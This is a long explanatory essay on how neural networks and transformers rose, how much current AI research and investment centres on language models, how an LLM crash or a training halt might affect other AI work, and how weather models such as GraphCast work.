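The next step is to work back to the hidden units. Suppose that raising an output unit's total would increase the error at a rate of 0.1, and that a hidden unit feeds it with weight −2. Raising the hidden unit's activity then changes the error at a rate of −0.2, so making that unit more active would reduce the error. If the hidden unit feeds several others, the method adds up these effects. It repeats the calculation layer by layer until it reaches the inputs, and the results determine how to adjust every weight. This works only if the units respond smoothly. With an abrupt on-off threshold, a tiny change usually has no effect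 on the output, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, tested back-propagation on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. The network had to complete statements such as "Colin has aunt ...". After training on 100 of the 104 possible statements, it completed the remaining four correctly. Its hidden units came to represent a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family, none of which the input stated. The researchers also found that this kind of training rarely got stuck on poor solutions, although many people had expected it to.

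David Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Pearl's 1982 paper had cited his model of how people read. The work on backpropagation took place at an institute for cognitive science, with money from a private foundation and the US Navy's personnel and training research programme. By then, AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks, so a conventional AI laboratory would have been unlikely to host the work.

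The first prominent application of neural networks came from Bell Labs, a telephone company's laboratory. In the mid-1980s it began training them to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to read ZIP codes automatically. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR built the technology into machines that read bank cheques. Neural networks still remained marginal until the 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM. Much of the later work took place in Canada, where Geoffrey Hinton had moved partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in President Reagan's missile defence programme.

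### Gaming chips and the transformer

A neural network mostly needs a huge number of simple multiplications and additions, which can happen at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, do this well, while an ordinary processor is good at carrying out complicated instructions one after another. Sara Hooker reports in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

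AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built with Hinton in Toronto, made the advantage hard to ignore. They trained it on two gaming graphics cards, using about 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Some of the losing programs used specialised methods that their makers had refined for years.

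The transformer came out of research on machine translation. Translation networks had used attention for several years, but as an addition to designs that read a sentence one word at a time. In 2017, Google's *Attention Is All You Need* removed the word-by-word part and kept attention. The network could then process all the words of a training sentence at once, which suited GPUs much better. It set a record for English-to-German translation after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs.

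Other researchers soon borrowed the design. In 2018 OpenAI and Google trained transformers on large amounts of general text, which led to today's LLMs. In 2020 another Google team cut photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. It did slightly worse than older designs when trained on ImageNet's usual training set, but better when trained on 300 million images. Researchers also adopted attention for speech recognition, protein prediction and weather forecasting.

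### The hardware lottery

Hooker says a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it may be no better than its rivals. Her main example of an idea that lost at first and succeeded later is neural networks. She dates the earliest version of backpropagation to 1963, and most of the other necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks were not widely accepted until the 2010s. The specialised AI computers of the 1980s mostly favoured the logic-based languages of symbolic AI. Chips for neural networks did appear in the 1990s, but without a consumer market they were too expensive to keep improving.

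Hardware was probably only part of the explanation. Bell Labs got neural networks to read digits with the computers of the time, and AlexNet needed a large collection of labelled photographs as well as GPUs. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

She fears that the lottery is becoming harder to win with an unusual idea. By her 2020 figures, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers concentrate on methods with proven customers. Her example is capsule networks, a design meant to recognise objects better when they are rotated, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to LLMs and warns that chips designed around transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such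 as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it from left to right. That example is weaker than Hooker's because many text diffusion models use transformers.

How far this locks the field into LLMs depends on which computations the chips speed up. Most AI chips speed up matrix multiplication, which nearly all neural networks need, so they favour neural networks in general and not only LLMs. A successor that relied on the same arithmetic could run on chips that LLM companies had paid for, much as AlexNet ran on chips that gamers had paid for. A method with very different arithmetic would be at a disadvantage even if it were better. If manufacturers built chips that could run only transformers, the lock-in would be much stronger.

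One way out, recommended by *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), is for researchers to write algorithms for new kinds of chips before the chips are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build them. Specialised hardware did not save expert systems. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, recounts how general-purpose workstations, which had far more customers, overtook the Lisp machines. But he notes that research laboratories bought most of the Lisp machines, in small numbers, whereas some of the richest companies in the world make today's AI chips. A surprise therefore seems more likely to come from within neural networks than from outside them.

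### What the successors lived on

Most of these ideas benefited from the protection of another discipline. IBM's speech group did not have to satisfy linguists, and Rumelhart did not have to satisfy Minsky. Pearl's case is less clear, because he worked within AI, though in a minority. The transformer did not need this protection, because by 2017 neural networks were already the dominant approach and Google had an obvious use for better translation.

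The data and hardware often existed for reasons unrelated to the research. Lawyers needed the depositions, the Canadian parliament had to publish in two languages, and people put photographs on the web to share them. Bayesian networks were again an exception, because human experts could supply many of the probabilities and an ordinary computer could do the calculations.

This history only partly supports the view that a dominant approach holds better ideas back. Haigh writes that AI became more varied after the crash, as loss of faith in the old methods made room for others. But the most important of these had started during the boom, and some were not widely adopted until long after it ended. Statistical speech recognition took about 20 years to enter the mainstream of language research, and 26 years passed between the backpropagation paper in *Nature* and AlexNet. If LLMs stalled, their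 eventual replacement might already exist, but it could still take a long time to work well enough to attract much money.

There might also be no replacement, and a history of successful ideas understates that risk. Artificial life, which included simulated evolution and insect-like robots, was one of the three main approaches to AI according to a 1996 textbook, but it later fizzled out as a unified field. Case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one, dominated the main American AI conference in 1990, but few people outside the field have heard of it now. Other ideas must have disappeared without a record when their grants were cancelled. But being ignored for decades doesn't prove that an idea is bad, since a student who looked for neural networks in an AI textbook in the early 1980s would have found nothing.

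## How much of AI research is now about language models

In the 1980s, neural networks survived because a few people worked on them before they performed well. A successor to today's LLMs would need the same kind of early work, so it matters how many AI researchers still work on something other than LLMs. Most academic AI research is published as conference papers or online preprints, so counting them gives at least a partial answer.

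### Narrowing before ChatGPT

People worried that AI research was becoming too uniform even before the LLM boom. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) were concerned about deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. They took the AI papers from arXiv, where researchers post their work, often before peer review. They used a program to group words that tended to occur together in the abstracts into several hundred topics, and to estimate how much of each abstract belonged to each topic.

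They measured diversity in three ways. "Balance" is how evenly research is spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure adds up the distances between topics, counting two topics as far apart if they rarely occur in the same paper, and ignores how popular each one is. The Rao-Stirling measure accounts for both popularity and distance. For every pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the research by the distance between them, then adds up the results. Suppose a field has only two topics, at a distance of 1. If each has half of the research, the Rao-Stirling score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If one has 90%, that score falls to 0.09, but the Weitzman score stays the same because the unpopular topic still exists.

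Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses, and then stagnated from 2017. The Weitzman results were less consistent. So diversity stopped growing, and may have begun to fall, several years before ChatGPT. Klinger and his co-authors concede that relative measures can understate the range of ideas in a growing field. For example, if the number of papers on a method stays at a hundred a year while the field doubles, the method's share halves.

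Private laboratories studied a narrower range of topics than the rest on all three measures, even in samples of equal size. They concentrated on language, vision, online recommendations and the hardware for deep learning, and did less work on health, ethics and methods based on logic. Their papers also received about twice as many citations on average, and differences in topic explained only a small part of the gap. After Klinger and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were also among the narrowest institutions, though the estimates for individual institutions were imprecise.

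In a newer study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, including 440,000 in computer science. For each year they drew random pairs of papers from the same discipline and measured how far their technical vocabulary differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The average difference barely changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell almost in a straight line, by about 0.0019 a year until 2022 and 0.0011 a year after that. These changes are tiny because two random papers share hardly any terms. LLMs therefore didn't start the trend towards shared vocabulary, which has slowed slightly since they became popular.

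This is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because it covers all of computer science. If AI papers make up a growing share of the field, a random pair of papers will more often both be about AI, and the average distance will fall even if AI research is as varied as ever. Uniform page layout can also make papers seem more similar. Biomedical papers seemed to be converging quickly until Bekkerman and colleagues removed stock phrases about licensing and authors' contributions. Computer science papers have also become more uniform in layout, but the researchers filtered only the biomedical ones.

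### Why one count gives 19% and another 42%

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted LLM papers among 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025: ACL (language), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (general machine learning). A program extracted keywords from each paper's title and author-supplied keywords, and a paper counted if any extracted keyword contained "language model". Fewer than 340 papers qualified each year through 2022. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, which was 19% of the 19,800 papers the five conferences accepted that year.

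PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* puts the share at more than twice that. Of 5,410 posters at the conference, 2,260, or 42%, showed some sign of LLMs or "foundation models", large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

The two counts differ in venue, year and keyword rule. The choice of venue probably doesn't explain the gap, and may even hide part of it. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to classify 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences by their titles and abstracts. By 2024, it classed over 60% of papers at language conferences as LLM-related, around 20% at machine learning conferences and about 10% in computer vision. Applying those shares to the papers that the five conferences accepted in 2024 gives about 26% overall. ICLR alone should have a lower share, since it lacks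 ACL's many language papers.

The extra year explains some of the gap. The share in the five-conference count rose from 8% to 19% in two years, and one more year at that pace would bring it to about 24%.

Most of the rest of the gap must come from the keyword rule. A paper on AI agents or step-by-step reasoning can be entirely about LLMs without having "language model" among its extracted keywords. The blog's category catches more such papers, but it can also include papers on foundation models that handle no language. The blog does not give its exact rule, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. The choice of rule can change the count a lot, though. In the five-conference data for 2025, the exact label "large language models" applies to only about 1,296 papers, barely a third of those that the broader phrase catches.

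| Papers counted | What makes a paper count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five conferences, 2025 | The label "large language models" | 7% |
| Five conferences, 2025 | A keyword containing "language model" | 19% |
| Machine learning conferences, 2024 | An LLM's judgement of the title and abstract | About 20% |
| ICLR, 2026 | Any sign of an LLM or foundation model | 42% |

A paper can rely on an LLM without being mainly about it, so a broad rule for counting LLM papers is more useful than a narrow one for judging what research a stall in LLMs would disrupt. Even under the broadest of these rules, more than half of the ICLR posters had no visible connection to LLMs.

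### Language researchers at general conferences

Some of the growth at conferences such as ICLR came from researchers who already studied language. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established language researchers. They published about 4% of their papers at general machine learning venues in 2015 and 31% in 2025, while the share at language venues fell from about 80% to 63%. The proportion of newcomers who published most of their first three papers at general machine learning venues also rose, from 5% of those who entered the field in 2019 to 21% of those who entered in 2024.

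These researchers may have changed their subject or only where they publish. Jurgens distinguished these explanations by comparing where papers on the same topic appeared before and after 2020. With broad subject categories, 58% of the gain at machine learning venues came from authors sending the same kind of work to a different venue. With finer categories, changes of topic explained more of the loss at language venues. Authors also have a motive to switch venues. Jurgens estimates that a paper at a general machine learning venue gets 75% to 118% more citations than a similar paper at a language venue.

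The number of LLM papers at NeurIPS can jump without an equal number of vision or theory researchers abandoning their existing work.

### Crowding out or growth

At the five conferences, LLM research is better described as adding to other work than as taking places, students and attention from it. Papers without a "language model" keyword rose 44%, from about 11,200 in 2023 to 16,100 in 2025. At NeurIPS, established topics such as optimisation and graph neural networks (networks for data about connections, such as molecules) lost share but still produced many papers. Papers on diffusion models, which mostly generate images and video, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

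Some of this growth depends on LLMs. Some of the 16,100 papers must use LLMs without including the keyword. Reinforcement learning papers rose from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, and Khanbayov and Kurban suspect that the recent acceleration comes partly from the use of reinforcement learning to train LLMs.

The case for crowding out is strongest in language research. Papers on neural machine translation at ACL peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022. Papers on older tasks, such as working out which sense of a word a sentence uses, have levelled off or declined in number. But LLMs can do many of these tasks, so researchers may have left because little remained to be solved. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups over 100,000 papers from 22 conferences by topic and also finds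 translation flat or declining. It reports the same for graph neural networks, although papers on them increase steadily in the five-conference count. Its data for 2025 are incomplete, which would make any topic look weaker in the final year.

Software engineering offers a more detailed test, because *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2026) classified every research paper at the field's three main conferences since 2018, whether or not it involved AI. By 2025, 55% of the papers involved AI and 43% involved LLMs. The conferences published an average of 449 papers a year from 2018 to 2022 and 671 a year from 2023 to 2025. Between those periods, the yearly average rose by 207 for AI papers and by about 15 for all other papers.

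Work without AI grew slightly overall, but not everywhere. Two of the conferences published more papers without AI than before, while the third, FSE, published 38 fewer a year and added 31 AI papers. Work without AI shrank in 12 of 21 problem areas, including software design. Older deep learning methods became more common until 2022, then declined as LLMs took over. Saghi and her co-authors point out that data on accepted papers can't prove displacement. FSE may have rejected more papers without AI, or researchers may have submitted fewer.

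Their figures are more discouraging for anyone hoping for a successor to language models. Of 1,939 AI papers, 75.5% apply AI to a software problem and 20.2% evaluate it or support its use. Only 4.3% question the approach or develop alternatives, and ten papers rethink it or try to build new foundations. An AI model assigned these categories and agreed with two human coders on 83% and 86% of a sample, so the small percentages are approximate. Software engineering is also an applied field, where one would expect researchers to use new tools more often than they invent replacements. The equivalent figures for NeurIPS or ICLR would be more informative, but none of these studies provides them.

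LLMs have clearly concentrated attention within AI research, but the evidence that they have shrunk the rest of the field is limited to particular topics and conferences. It is harder to say how the rest would have fared without them. Some of the students and conference places that other topics gained may exist only because LLMs made AI popular, but some of the people now working on LLMs would otherwise have chosen those topics.

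### What paper counts miss

Counting papers gives each one the same weight, so the 1986 backpropagation paper in *Nature* would have added only one to the total for neural networks. A successor to LLMs could be just as inconspicuous now. At the five conferences in 2025, 40 papers had the keyword "world model" (a learned model that predicts how an environment will change) and 42 had "state space model" (a network design that can replace the transformer's attention). Both numbers had roughly quadrupled in a year, and Khanbayov and Kurban list both topics as candidates for a surge. When they tested their method on older data, only 19 of the 71 topics it picked later tripled.

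Paper counts also leave out research that companies don't publish. According to Xia and colleagues, Google ranked first or second for LLM papers every year from 2019 to 2023, but by 2024 universities such as Tsinghua were among the leaders. The universities may have caught up, or the companies may have published less of their research. If LLM companies publish a smaller share of their research than other laboratories do, paper counts understate the share of research effort that goes into LLMs.

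A topic's share of research also doesn't measure how quickly researchers could leave it. They took up LLMs very fast, and the five-conference count grew more than tenfold in three years. In software engineering, 92.6% of AI papers since 2023 address problems that the field was already studying, such as repairing faulty programs. Those problems would remain if LLMs stalled, and researchers who had changed tools once could do so again. But they adopted LLMs because LLMs already worked, and after a stall they might have to choose among methods that didn't work yet. Researchers who train neural networks could apply most of that skill to a new design, while those who mainly write instructions for a company's model would have fewer skills to transfer. In a survey that Saghi and colleagues analysed, one software engineering researcher feared that the next generation would become "AI-dependent prompt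 scribes".

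## Money, chips and research labour shared with language models

A team that doesn't work with language models still has to pay salaries, rent chips and write software. LLM companies help by drawing money into the field, but they also compete with everyone else for staff and hardware. If an LLM company got into trouble, the most likely way it would affect the makers of the hospital's scan reader is through this shared supply of money, staff and hardware.

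### Investment outside generative AI

Companies and funds put more money into AI in 2025 than in any earlier year. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts worldwide corporate investment at $581.7 billion, including mergers and public share sales. Private investment, such as venture capital, made up $344.7 billion of this. Generative AI companies, whose products create text, images, video or sound, received $170.9 billion, nearly half of the private total.

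That leaves $173.8 billion of private investment for the rest of AI. This is more than in 2024, but the size of the rise depends on which edition of the survey is used. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted $33.9 billion for generative AI in 2024 and $116.9 billion for everything else, which implies that investment outside generative AI grew by about 49%. The 2026 edition gives the rise in generative investment as "over 200%", but a rise from $33.9 billion to $170.9 billion would be about 400%. If generative investment roughly tripled, it was close to $57 billion in 2024. That would leave about $94.5 billion for everything else, and investment outside generative AI would have grown by as much as 84%.

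The 2025 edition also gives growth rates from which we can work out two earlier years.

| Year | All private AI investment | Generative AI | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $113.0 billion | About $4 billion | About $109 billion |
| 2023 | $104.3 billion | About $28.6 billion | About $75.7 billion |
| 2024 | $150.8 billion | $33.9 billion | $116.9 billion |
| 2025 (newer edition) | $344.7 billion | $170.9 billion | $173.8 billion |

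In 2023, investment in generative AI grew about sevenfold, while investment in the rest of AI fell by about 30%. Generative AI may not have caused that fall, because total private investment in AI had already dropped from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $113.0 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. Higher interest rates were also hurting start-ups of all kinds at the time. Since 2023, investment has grown in both categories, so LLMs have taken a much larger share of the money without reducing the amount that goes elsewhere.

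The columns don't cleanly separate LLMs from other AI. According to Our World in Data's *Global investment in generative AI* (2026), the data source identifies generative companies by keywords and industry tags and may misclassify some. An image generator counts as generative even if it contains no LLM. A data-centre company could count as "everything else" even if all its customers train LLMs.

A breakdown by purpose suggests that much of the new money went to companies closely tied to LLMs. The category for AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, which includes OpenAI and Anthropic, rose from $37.3 billion to $143.2 billion. That rise accounts for more than half of the increase in private investment. Robotics more than doubled, from $3.3 billion to $7.8 billion, but medicine and healthcare rose only from $10.8 billion to $11.8 billion, and self-driving vehicles fell from $9.4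 billion to $7.9 billion. These comparisons are rough because Stanford HAI changed the categories between editions. For example, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology now have their own entries, and some of that investment may previously have counted as medical.

Of the 3,499 AI companies that received funding for the first time in 2025, only 311 were generative AI companies. If the largest LLM companies could no longer raise money, total AI investment would collapse, but most AI start-ups would not be directly affected.

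### Who pays for the alternatives

Some start-ups, such as Yann LeCun's AMI Labs and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, are developing world models rather than LLMs. They need patient investors, and it matters whether those investors also have money in LLMs.

Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose "brains" for robots, has a backer that also funds LLMs. It raised $600 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $5.6 billion, in a round led by CapitalG. Alphabet owns both CapitalG and Google, which makes the Gemini models. If Gemini disappointed, Alphabet would have a good reason to keep its stake in robots, but it might also have less to spend on them. OpenAI raised 67 times as much as Physical Intelligence, $40 billion, in its March 2025 round.

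The investment figures exclude publicly traded companies and internal spending, so they miss a great deal of machine learning research at large companies. Google, for example, pays for both its weather models and Gemini out of revenue that comes mostly from advertising. Research funded this way could survive a collapse in LLM start-ups, though it now competes with data centres for money. According to *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were spending a record 60% of their operating cash flow on data centres, chips and other capital goods by June 2025.

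Governments are unlikely to fill a large gap in private funding. The United States awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, or $1.7 billion a year, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 alone. A university group costs far less than a start-up, so public money goes further than this comparison suggests. In China, however, state-backed investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin that China is also less exposed to a crash because its policy favours using AI in factories, logistics and public services.

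### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). It still spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before. This figure is adjusted, as the title of Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, indicates, so it probably leaves out some costs, which may be why Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives a loss of $13.5 billion.

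OpenAI's growth then slowed. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion, which would last almost three years at that rate, but its bills will grow in 2027, when a five-year, $300 billion contract with the cloud company Oracle begins. The contract averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current annualised revenue.

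OpenAI could therefore run out of money while its models were still improving and its customers still wanted them. But investors haven't given up on LLMs in general. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, went public in November 2026 and raised $81 billion, almost half of what private investors put into all non-generative AI companies in 2025.

The stock market has shown on a small scale how bad news might spread. On December 4, after the report of OpenAI's flat revenue, shares fell in the kinds of companies that supply OpenAI. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%, and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 8%, though Nvidia's chief executive had also just been through a difficult Senate hearing. Shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, hardly moved, and Anthropic might even gain from OpenAI's weakness. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*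 (Wheatley, 2026) describes a similar fall in AI stocks in October. A one-day fall in CoreWeave's shares would do little harm to a company that makes scan readers, but that company could lose access to chips if its cloud provider went bankrupt.

### Would a crash spare the rest of AI?

At an event in November 2025, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face said that the LLM bubble might burst the following year (Axios, *The AI bubble is actually an LLM bubble, Hugging Face CEO says*, 2025). He thought AI as a whole would be safe because LLMs are only "a subset of AI" (VOI, *The World Is Experiencing an "LLM Bubble," Not an AI Bubble*). He expected companies to turn to smaller, specialised models, which are cheaper and faster for many tasks. His company hosts such models, so he had a commercial interest in this view. As of early December 2026, the bubble, if there is one, hasn't burst.

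Delangue's argument is mainly about demand. A bank that needs a program to sort its customers' questions may well prefer a small model, and it would still need one after a crash. But a start-up that sells small models needs investors' money until its sales cover its costs. *Is the AI industry in a bubble?* cites an October 2025 Bank of America survey in which 54% of fund managers said that AI stocks were in a bubble and 38% disagreed. The question was about AI stocks in general, and investors who think in such broad terms may not distinguish LLMs from other AI when they sell.

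*Understanding the AI Bubble*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that AI applications have too little investment, that the hardware for running models needs more, and that a bubble is most likely in the hardware for training them. On this view, a product built on an LLM could be a safer investment than a new kind of network that needs expensive training, and Delangue's division between LLMs and other AI would be the wrong way to predict who loses money.

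Debt makes a crash more likely to spread beyond one part of the industry. The Bulletin reports that companies were taking on about $100 billion of AI-related debt per quarter in 2025, and that some deals were circular. Nvidia, for example, planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy more Nvidia chips. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose a customer and an investment. A lender that lost money on data centres might also become more cautious about lending to a robot manufacturer. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. Losses that large would affect every risky investment, including those unrelated to AI.

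Private AI investment fell by 28% between 2021 and 2023, but investors still put more than $100 billion into the field in 2023. The dot-com crash was much harsher, but it also ended. Axios points out that Pets.com and Webvan disappeared while Amazon and Google grew. Amazon's shares first lost more than 90% of their value, which suggests that investors were poor at telling good internet companies from bad ones. Amazon and Google both existed before the crash and are famous because they survived it, and nobody knows how many equally promising companies ran out of cash in 2001.

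Others expect a crash to help the alternatives, because it would leave idle chips and unemployed researchers. The dot-com companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and newcomers later bought it cheaply and used it for decades. In the Bulletin, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University doubts that AI chips would have the same effect. He writes that they usually lose their economic value within a few years, as better chips appear, and that heavy use also wears them out quickly. He expects that "three-year-old chips at firesale prices" wouldn't help newcomers challenge the largest companies, which could easily afford new ones.

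He is probably right about competing with Google, but researchers testing a new idea don't always need to do that. A three-year-old chip performs the same multiplications as it did when it was new. If a university could buy a few hundred of them for a tenth of the original price, it could run experiments that it can't afford today, provided it could also pay for the electricity. But the chips would have to be used soon. Unlike unused cable, they would be obsolete after ten years, so cheap chips would help alternatives that are ready for larger experiments and do little for ideas that still need a decade of theory. Power lines and some power stations would last longer.

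An engineer who lost a job at an LLM company could move to work on world models only if a company or university could pay a salary. After the 1987 crash, openings for young researchers shrank just when the field needed new approaches.

A crash would probably hurt most AI start-ups for a few years, including many that don't use LLMs. Research at universities and at companies with large profits from other businesses would be better protected. Delangue may be right about which products people will still want, but their makers could find it harder to raise money in the meantime than he expects.

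### AI as research labour

LLMs also now write much of the code for machine learning research, including code for systems that contain no LLM. A researcher who wants to compare two ways of detecting tumours can ask an AI agent to prepare the images, write the training program, run it and plot the results. Stanford HAI cites studies that found productivity gains of 26% in software development, and reports that 24% of respondents in the technology sector had scaled up AI agents for software engineering in 2025. These figures predate the latest models, so the present effect is probably larger.

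When coding gets faster, research speeds up by a smaller amount, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a project. A 26% gain in coding productivity cuts that part to about 32% of the original total, so the project finishes 8% sooner. Even if coding took no time, the other 60% would remain. To speed up research much more, agents would also have to help plan experiments and interpret results.

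Bekkerman and colleagues found few signs of a broader transformation up to 2025 in the scientific papers they collected. Of 14,484 words, 796 became significantly more common after 2022 and stayed that way, including "underscore" and "establish", which LLMs tend to favour. But the structure of computer science papers changed in much the same way as before. One exception was that author teams in Asian computer science began to grow faster. Such measures would miss many benefits, since a paper that took half as long to produce could look the same.

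If LLMs stopped improving, the research labour they provide would not disappear, because existing models would keep working. Researchers looking for a replacement could use them to write and run tests of many designs, even if people had to come up with the designs. Anyone with enough hardware can keep running a model whose weights are public, such as Amazon's Ergo. Access to a private model depends on its owner staying in business, or on somebody buying the weights. Prices might rise, since OpenAI spends far more than it earns. But part of that spending goes on developing the next model, and a company that stopped trying to build better models could save that money. Researchers in other fields would keep most of the help they already had, but would not get the improvements they expected.

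### A halt to frontier training

A safety halt would have different effects from a crash, because it could stop the largest training runs while customers kept paying for existing models. The simplest rule would limit each training run to a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

Most narrow systems take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Suppose the makers of the scan reader had 100 modern chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran them nonstop for a month, or about 2.6 million seconds. The chips would perform 100 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million = 2.6 × 10²³ operations. The makers could repeat this training run almost 400 times before reaching 10²⁶, and a typical medical image model needs much less than one such run.

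The rule would be harder to apply to a narrow system made from an LLM. Training an existing model further on X-rays takes relatively few operations, but regulators could decide to add those used to train the original model. The original training alone might then put the product over the limit. A limit could also stop some alternatives to LLMs. A world model trained on enormous amounts of video might need as many operations as a leading LLM, and a limit based only on computing power would apply equally to both. An exemption for narrow systems wouldn't cover a world model meant to be general.

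A halt would also free a large amount of hardware. According to data from the research group Epoch AI in the Stanford HAI survey, OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, roughly half of it on research and development. If it could no longer train larger models, it could offer that capacity to other customers or use it for smaller experiments. Unlike in a crash, it would still have customers to help pay for the electricity. But its investors put in money on the promise of much better models. If they withdrew because of the halt, chip orders would fall, and other machine learning could face many of the effects of a crash even though no rule restricted it.

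## Narrow systems in use and the parts they share with language models

Whether trouble at the LLM companies would affect a particular product depends partly on what the product is made of. Some AI systems commonly cited as unrelated to chatbots are unrelated, but others now include parts made from an LLM, and most share methods with LLMs. The usual examples are weather models, protein predictors, fraud detectors, scan readers and driverless taxis.

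### Weather

Traditional weather forecasting solves the equations of air movement and heat on a supercomputer. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network from Google DeepMind that learns from records of past weather instead.

GraphCast takes in two snapshots of the global atmosphere, one current and one from six hours earlier, which together show how the weather is changing. Each snapshot is a grid of about a million points, roughly 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has 227 numbers. Five describe conditions at the surface, such as temperature and rainfall, and six describe conditions such as wind and humidity at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere.

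The network first transfers this information to a more even set of points, because lines of longitude crowd together near the poles. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) gives this distortion as the reason for GraphCast's design. The researchers built the new points from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. They split each triangle into four, six times over, which gave 40,962 points spread evenly around the globe. They also kept the connections from every stage, so some points have links thousands of kilometres long as well as links to their near neighbours.

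The network then updates the numbers at every point over 16 rounds. In each round, it computes a "message" for every connection from the numbers at the two ends, adds up the messages that reach each point, and uses the total to update that point. Short connections carry local effects, and long ones let conditions over the Pacific affect the forecast for Europe within a few rounds. Finally, the network converts the result into changes from the latest snapshot at each point on the original grid. If the pressure at some point is now 1,010 hectopascals and the network outputs −3, the forecast for six hours later is 1,007.

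To forecast further ahead, GraphCast takes its own forecast as the latest snapshot and repeats the process, 40 times for a ten-day forecast. An LLM also generates text by feeding each predicted word back in, but GraphCast's designers did not need to borrow this from language models, because physics-based forecasts have always advanced in steps.

GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather data, and its training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips. Even at the chips' top speed, that is only about 2 × 10²² operations. Lam and colleagues compared its forecasts with those of the best physics model on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and time ahead. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. However, its longer forecasts became blurred because its training penalised the square of each error. When a storm might go either left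 or right, the safest output was a smear across both paths.

Google DeepMind's current hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, deals with this by making many forecasts. It still steps forward from two snapshots, but the middle of the network now consists of 24 transformer layers (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). Each run receives 32 random numbers, so the forecasts differ. During training the model makes two forecasts at a time, and for each quantity the penalty is their average error minus half the gap between them. Suppose a storm's winds reach 100 knots. Forecasts of 90 and 110 have an average error of 10 and a gap of 20, so the penalty is 10 − 10 = 0. Two forecasts of 90 would get a penalty of 10. Over many storms, the model does best when its forecasts differ by about as much as the weather is uncertain.

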